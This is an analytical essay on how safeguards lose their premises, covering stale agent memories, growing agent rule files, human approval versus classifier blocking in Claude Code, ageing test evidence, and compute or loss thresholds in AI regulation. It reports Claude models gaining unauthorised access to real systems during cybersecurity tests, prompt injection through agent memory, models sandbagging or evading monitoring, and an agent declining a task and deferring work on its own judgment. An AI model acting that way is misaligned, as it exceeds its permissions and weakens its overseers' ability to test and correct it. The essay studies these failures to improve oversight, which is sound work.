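An event trigger works only if somebody connects the event with the premise. A manager who announces that the company has bought a coding agent is unlikely to mention the tests' miss rate. STALE, a benchmark of outdated memories by Chao and colleagues, tests whether language models make such connections. In half of its 400 scenarios, the user's old and new statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the cyclist's broken leg.

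The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much worse when the question took the old fact for granted:

| Question | Correct when both statements concern the same fact | Correct when one fact undermines another |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks whether the old fact still holds** | 92% | 69% |
| **Takes the old fact for granted** | 30% | 14% |
| **Needs the new fact but mentions neither** | 71% | 55% |

The model could usually tell that a memory was out of date when someone asked, but routine checks and requests that rely on an outdated premise rarely include that question.

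Separate memory programs did not solve the problem. When the new information arrived, the best existing one, LightMem, had the outdated memory among its top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. Chao and colleagues' own prototype decides whether to keep, replace or retire each memory that new information might affect when that information arrives. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%. It rejected outdated premises about three-quarters of the time, but it used the new fact in practical advice in only 32% to 43% of cases. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracking which memories depend on one another, much as Doyle's program did for beliefs, and keeping invalid memories as a historical record.

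### Exceptions that report their own expiry

Programmers have a simpler solution for one kind of rule, the exception. Compilers and tests often complain about something that a programmer has decided to tolerate for now. The usual way to silence the complaint is permanent, so the exception remains after the reason for it has gone. In the programming language Rust, a programmer can instead write that a complaint is expected:

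```rust
#[expect(unused_variables, reason = "refunds will need the name later")]
fn refund(amount: u32, customer: &str) {
    pay_back(amount);
}
```

The function does not use `customer` yet, and the `expect` attribute suppresses the compiler's warning about it. Once someone writes code that uses `customer`, the compiler warns that the expectation is unfulfilled. The older attribute, `allow`, would have stayed in the file without triggering a warning.

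Pytest, a testing tool for the language Python, has a similar feature for tests that fail for a known reason:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, raises=TimeoutError,
                   reason="the bank's test server is too slow")
def test_refund():
    assert refund(20) == "paid"
```

Pytest still runs the test. While the server is slow, pytest reports an expected failure and the test run succeeds. When the bank speeds up the server, the test passes, and `strict=True` makes pytest treat the unexpected pass as a failure. Somebody then has to remove the exception.

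Both tools detect the symptom rather than the reason for the exception. If the function in the Rust example had a second unused variable, the expected warning would still occur after the first came into use, so the compiler would not report the exception as out of date. The `raises` setting in pytest reduces this problem because only a timeout counts as the expected failure. Without it, a new bug could make the test fail after the server had improved, and the exception would hide the bug. Pytest also lets a programmer mark a test as an expected failure without running it, but then pytest cannot detect that the exception is out of date.

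### Why rule files grow

Instructions written in plain language have no such mechanism. Coding agents read standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and programmers often add a line after an agent makes a mistake. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 such instructions in 1,867 software repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime.

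Chakrabarti found that people were less likely to delete older instructions. The chance of deletion roughly halved with every 3.1 updates to the file, whereas it should have risen if people deleted instructions because they had gone out of date. He estimates that people never individually delete about three-quarters of instructions. His explanation is that they forget why an instruction is there, and so dare not remove it. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits this account.

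Because an instruction's chance of deletion falls as it ages, the file never settles at a stable size. Suppose a team adds five instructions at each update. If every instruction always had a 6% chance of deletion per update, the file would level off at about 5/0.06 ≈ 83 instructions. But if the chance starts at 6% and halves every 3.1 updates, about 74% of instructions are never deleted, and the file grows for as long as people add to it. In practice, someone eventually rewrites the whole file. Two-thirds of all deleted instructions were removed in updates that cut at least 75% of a file, and afterwards the files grew faster than before.

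Testing which instructions are still necessary takes a lot of work if no one recorded the reasons for them. Two instructions may serve the same purpose, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both does. To be certain, a team would have to test every combination of instructions, and the median file has 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations (2³⁹). Recording the reason for each instruction makes most of these tests unnecessary.

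Chakrabarti tested this remedy on AI agents that maintained a set of instructions for another model over 51 rounds, with feedback about requirements they could not see. Agents that could write a comment beside each instruction, explaining which failure had prompted it, ended with sets 1.4% larger than a reference set. Without comments, the sets were 211% larger. Both groups met only 44% of the hidden requirements, about half as many as the reference set, so the comments removed the surplus but did not help the agents find what was missing. Without comments, stronger models accumulated more surplus. Fewer than 1% of instructions in public files include a reason.

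### A six-week record of failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) follows one set of rules, for a repository that three AI agent tools edit every day. The author uses the repository for job applications, language study and deadlines. Any repeatable mistake by an agent had to lead to a written rule or an automated check. Rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Limiting the length of the main rule file shortened that file, but the rules moved into other files. The author then cut the total by a third by hand, and it began to grow again.

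Over six weeks, the author recorded 118 failures. The largest group was 48 stale documents, which described files, counts or procedures that had since changed. This share depends on how hard the author looked, because 35 of the 48 came from audits on a single day. Without that day, stale documents account for 13 of 83 failures. Still, after each new check for one kind of stale statement, another kind appeared within one to nine days.

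A language model audits the documents once a month, which is a form of calendar review. To test this, the author ran the audit three times with each of three models on a copy of the repository that contained 47 known stale statements. A single audit found an average of 50% of them with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 26% with Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures may be too high, because a language model had originally found 22 of the 47 in an earlier audit. At least 93% of each audit's findings were correct, so they are worth acting on, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the documents are current.

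Three Sonnet audits together found 64% of the statements. They would have found about 87% if each audit had an independent 50% chance of finding each statement, so repeating the audit helped less than one might expect. All nine audits by the three models missed the same 12 statements. The audits found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that could not be detected without the repository's history. A review is therefore most likely to miss an outdated document that agrees with every other document.

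### Replaying old failures without the rule

When a failure has not recurred since a team adopted a rule, the rule may be working, or it may no longer be necessary. The team can distinguish the two only by taking the rule away. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for five past failures, using copies of the repository from just before each fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times without the fix and three times with it:

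| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix | Did the situation the fix governs arise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaving old counts in documents** | Automated check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| **Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed** | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| **Using a forbidden dash in a letter** | Automated check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No. No draft contained the dash. |
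| **Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command** | Guard that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No. The agent never tried the command. |
| **Greatly overestimating how long a task will take** | Written rule | No result | No result | No. The agent declined the task. |

The check on counts is clearly worth keeping. For the other four, the last column matters more than the zeros. Both versions kept a separate written ban on the dash, so the agent had a reason to avoid it even without the check. In the last scenario, the agent read the computer's real clock, concluded that deadlines in the old copy were imminent, and followed another rule to put off non-essential work. A simulated clock would have prevented this.

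A retirement test passes trivially when the situation the rule covers never arises, just as the audit of long changes does in a week without any long changes. The guard against dangerous commands had nothing to block in the replays, but in 74 recorded sessions of ordinary work it blocked all four attempts to overwrite shared history and 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders. Retiring the whole guard because of the replays would have removed a protection that was in regular use.

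Only the rule about reversed decisions had a fair test with a clean result, and the cause of that result is uncertain. The original failures happened with other models or another agent tool, so the newer model may be better, or the reconstructed task may lack whatever caused the mistake. Running the original model on the same task would help distinguish these explanations. If the original model also passes, the reconstructed task is not a good test.

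A rule can also be useless because it never worked. On an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimates were at least twice the actual time in two of three runs without the written rule and two of three with it. This suggests the rule made no difference, but three runs each way are too few to be sure.

### What three clean runs can show

Three runs without a failure are weak evidence that a rule can go. If an agent fails with probability p each time, the chance of three clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

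(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

An agent that quoted the wrong decision 63% of the time would still produce three clean runs in one attempt out of 20. More runs lower the limit:

| Runs with no failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| **3** | 63% |
| **6** | 39% |
| **29** | 10% |
| **59** | 5% |
| **299** | 1% |

Such tests need not be expensive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each, so 299 runs of one task would cost about $35. But the limit would apply only to that task. Ten runs on each of 30 varied tasks would be more informative about ordinary work.

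How low the limit has to be depends on how often the situation arises and how much harm each failure does. If an agent faces a situation 200 times a year, a failure rate of 1% means two failures a year. Two misplaced dashes a year wouldn't justify keeping a rule, but losing unsaved notes twice a year might. Keeping a rule can also cause problems. The guard once blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm recurred weeks later.

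A team can gather evidence about an automated check from real work by letting it run without blocking anything and logging how often it would have blocked something. This is suitable only where someone can undo any resulting damage. It isn't possible for a written rule, because an agent that can read the rule may already be following it.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest it, and suggests that software could rerun the tests whenever the model changes. Chakrabarti warns against letting software delete rules as well, because it will sometimes remove an instruction that is there for a good reason. He advises keeping a person in the process and excluding instructions that matter for safety. The cost of testing is another reason to exclude them. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a team would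 need about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost around $3,500 for a single task. For most protections, it is cheaper to keep the rule.

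## Premises that can fail in the oversight of AI systems

A safeguard is worth having only while its premises hold. Companies and governments already use rules to oversee AI systems and are proposing more, but some of the premises behind these rules are weakening, and nobody regularly checks others.

### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, periodically publishes assessments of the harm its models could do. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument has four premises: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent some of the remaining harm.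 In effect, the rule is that the company may keep using a model while its assessed risk stays low.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

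The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. Its feedback led METR to make minor changes, none of which affected the conclusions.

The two organisations therefore agree on the verdict but not on how well each part of the argument supports it. If the models become much more capable, METR's main reason for the verdict will no longer hold, even if the safeguards and training are as good as before.

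That premise is already weakening. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its "low" rating for the risk from AI that automates AI research, but with less conviction, because models now score so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests that the tests can no longer register much improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for this risk since its previous report, so anyone comparing the verdicts in the two reports has to check whether they refer to the same threshold.

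To find out when limited capability stops being a good reason, Anthropic could give a model a harmful side task, run its usual monitoring and count how often the model completes the task unnoticed. Anthropic would have to decide in advance what rate is too high. A low rate would be weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested and held back. Anthropic lists this problem among its report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow. If capabilities can change suddenly, any fixed interval between reviews might be too long.

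The August report covers February to July, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. If outside review were the only check, a premise that failed in early February could have gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Anthropic also reviews models before it uses them internally, which shortens the delay if that review tests the same premise.

### Human approval of agents' actions

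Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. The premise of this rule is that people examine what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

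An approval rate cannot show whether people are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user who rejects exactly those 10 approves 99% of the requests. A careless user who rejects 70 at random approves only 93%, but that includes about nine of the dangerous ones. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people had become less careful or that the agent was making fewer bad requests.

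A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who stops it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

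The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Users do push back on some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though many of those rejections may be about preferences rather than danger.

A quarter of interactive sessions with the agent start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If a company audited only the prompts its employees answered, every action that never produced a prompt would pass the audit without being checked.

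Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, uses an AI classifier to decide which actions to block. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Anthropic ran the study to justify its own product, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is too large to be explained by modest flaws in the study's design.

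The classifier's success depends on the kind of danger. In March it missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite shared history. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The company still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

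Claude Code's auto mode also falls back on the weaker check, asking the user, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. People may look more carefully at a prompt that follows several blocks, but the study did not test this. When no user is present, the program stops instead, which does not depend on anyone's attention.

A company could keep planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands and record the share that its employees catch. If the company set a minimum acceptable share, this would be a safety performance indicator for human approval. The company could still use the approval rate to measure how often the agent interrupts people.

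### How test evidence ages

Results like the classifier's 89% apply to one version of a system under particular conditions. Suppose a company tests an agent that answers customers' emails and finds that it never leaks personal data. Three ordinary changes could make the result out of date:

| Change | What the old test covered | What may now happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools:** the agent gains access to the web | An agent that could send data only to the customer who wrote | It posts personal data on a public website. |
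| **Memory:** the agent keeps notes between conversations | Conversations that began without notes | An attacker plants an instruction in one conversation, and the agent follows it in another. |
| **Model:** the supplier installs a new one | The old model's reactions to suspicious requests | The new model treats one of these requests as legitimate. |

Evidence that an agent cannot do something goes out of date faster than evidence that it can. A better tool will not make an agent that has broken into a test network less able to do so, but an agent that failed might have succeeded with a better tool, more time or a different prompt. A conclusion that an agent poses little risk because its capabilities are limited depends on such failures, so changes to the agent's tools or memory should trigger revalidation, as should a new model.

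Evidence can be out of date by the time it is published. For Anthropic's article of 7 August, the company Trajectory Labs tested coding agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of Codex. The tests used the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI had released a new version of the Codex mode by the time the article appeared, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results.

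If the 720 attempts were independent, finding no successes would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attackers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at one scenario are likely to fail together. If each scenario counts only once, the limit is about 4%. The attackers had also tuned their attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence of how well attacks tuned on a current model would work.

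A test can run on a false premise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the open internet. If the test program had tried to reach an outside address before each run, it would probably have exposed the mistake at once.

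Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, which staff noticed only in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

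METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. The January incident does not contradict this, because it happened in a test. But it went undiscovered for about seven months, so an absence of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. Safeguards can also lapse unnoticed. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to the security blogger, and the company then changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks to a worse one.

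### The EU's threshold for training compute

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by using a quantity that developers know before testing. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The premise is that training compute tracks capability closely enough to identify the models that need this attention.

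Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. If a model needed 10²⁵ operations when the EU adopted the threshold, an equally capable model would need an eighth as many three years later. The rule would still classify every model correctly by its compute, but the newer model would fall well below the threshold.

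Changes in training methods add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. At roughly that time, reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned more to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Act counts the compute used for reinforcement learning because it covers all training that improves a model before release. It does not count the compute that a finished model uses to work through a hard problem, although this can also improve the answer.

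The Act allows for the threshold being wrong in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose the risks in question. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The European Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to an amendment. The article sets no date by which the Commission must review the threshold, so it remains in force until someone challenges it.

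To detect a failure, the Commission could regularly test the strongest models just below the threshold. If they matched the models the threshold was meant to catch when the Act was passed, compute would no longer be a good enough guide to capability. The Commission would miss this if it monitored only the models above the threshold.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring what the compute achieves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens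 that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The premise is that loss tracks how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model is. Pachocki believes this because he thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence.

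Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, the loss will fall, but a compute threshold will not register the improvement. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a comment quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his own company's loss figures and setting out three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an overall measure of capability:

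| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| **GPT-4.5 and o3** | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. thezvi observes that in OpenAI's own data, pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

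Kaplan's second objection is that a company could very easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays as strong, for example by leaving out the kind of text used to measure the loss. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

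Comparing perplexity across companies is also difficult, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappiness" a probability of 1/8. One treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on the word is 8. The other divides it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but not differences caused by the choice of test text.

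The disagreement is narrower than it may appear, because Pachocki did not propose using loss alone. Kaplan wants companies to also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last of these is hard for outsiders to verify. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

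### Rules that undermine their own premises

Kaplan's first objection is that loss is already an incomplete guide to capability. The other two are about how companies would respond to a limit on loss. Loss and capability moved together in past models when nobody had a reason to separate them, but the limit would give every company a reason to do so.

A simple invented model shows the effect. Suppose a company's capability score rises by 1 point for each unit of effort it spends on pretraining and by 0.8 for each unit it spends on reinforcement learning. It spends 80 units on pretraining and 20 on reinforcement learning, and then its budget grows by 50 units:

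Before the increase: 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 96

No limit, all 50 units spent on pretraining: 130 + 0.8 × 20 = 146

Pretraining limited to 80 units: 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 136

The limit slows the company slightly, from 146 to 136. But capability rises by more than 40% while the loss stays the same, so a regulator who watches the loss would think nothing had changed. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, the extra capability would also come from the riskier method.

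How serious this is depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model whose pretraining has stopped improving. If reinforcement learning only makes use of what pretraining provides, the gains should eventually run out and the limit will start to hold. The nearly three years of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggest that this could take a long time.

A rule can also undermine its premise even when nobody is trying to get round it. Permission prompts depend on people paying attention, but each prompt uses up some of that attention. A manager who responds to a missed danger by adding prompts may make another miss more likely. The auto-merge rule similarly encourages people to split long changes, and a fault may then lie in how the pieces fit together.

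Evidence from before a rule is adopted cannot settle whether such a premise will remain true afterward. A trial helps only if the participants have the same incentives as they would under the real rule. For a limit on loss, a regulator could plot each new model's capability after training against its loss. If newer models were increasingly more capable than older ones with the same loss, the limit would be becoming less effective. The regulator could see this without knowing whether companies had changed their methods deliberately.

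### Fixed rules and conditional rules

Rule-makers can respond to failing premises by making rules conditional, so that they change when the evidence does. But there are good reasons to prefer fixed, simple rules. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance and know which duties will apply, but it learns how capable the model is only after paying for the training. A single number is also easier for outsiders to check.

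Fixed rules also give companies fewer chances to lobby. Whenever officials have to decide whether a premise still holds, the affected companies can press for the answer they prefer, and they often control the evidence. METR's reviews show how much power this gives them, even though METR reached critical conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and its redactions to the November assessment kept readers from judging most of the important evidence for themselves. Pachocki's proposal has the same problem, because someone would have to decide when a company's ability to monitor its models had reached the required milestone.

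A fixed rule does not change when its premise fails. A fixed compute threshold is predictable for developers, but it will cover a shrinking share of dangerous models if training becomes more efficient. Nor does a fixed threshold prevent lobbying, since companies will lobby over the original number. Once that number is clearly out of date, they can use its faults to argue for abolishing the rule.

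Regulators can make a rule adaptable and still fairly predictable by deciding in advance what evidence will change it and how. For instance, a law that applies to models above a compute threshold could require an annual test of the strongest model trained with less than half that compute. If that model reached a published reference score, the threshold would halve automatically. Developers could plan for this, and lobbyists would have to dispute a test result instead of negotiating a new number. The test would also need an expiry date, because companies might learn to make models underperform on it.

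Loosening a limit calls for more caution than tightening it, because the people who find the limit inconvenient have the most reason to say it is out of date. A law could therefore let the limit tighten automatically but require officials to publish a decision, with reasons, before relaxing it. But a limit that had become too strict would then stay in force until officials acted, and small developers might have to meet requirements meant for large ones.
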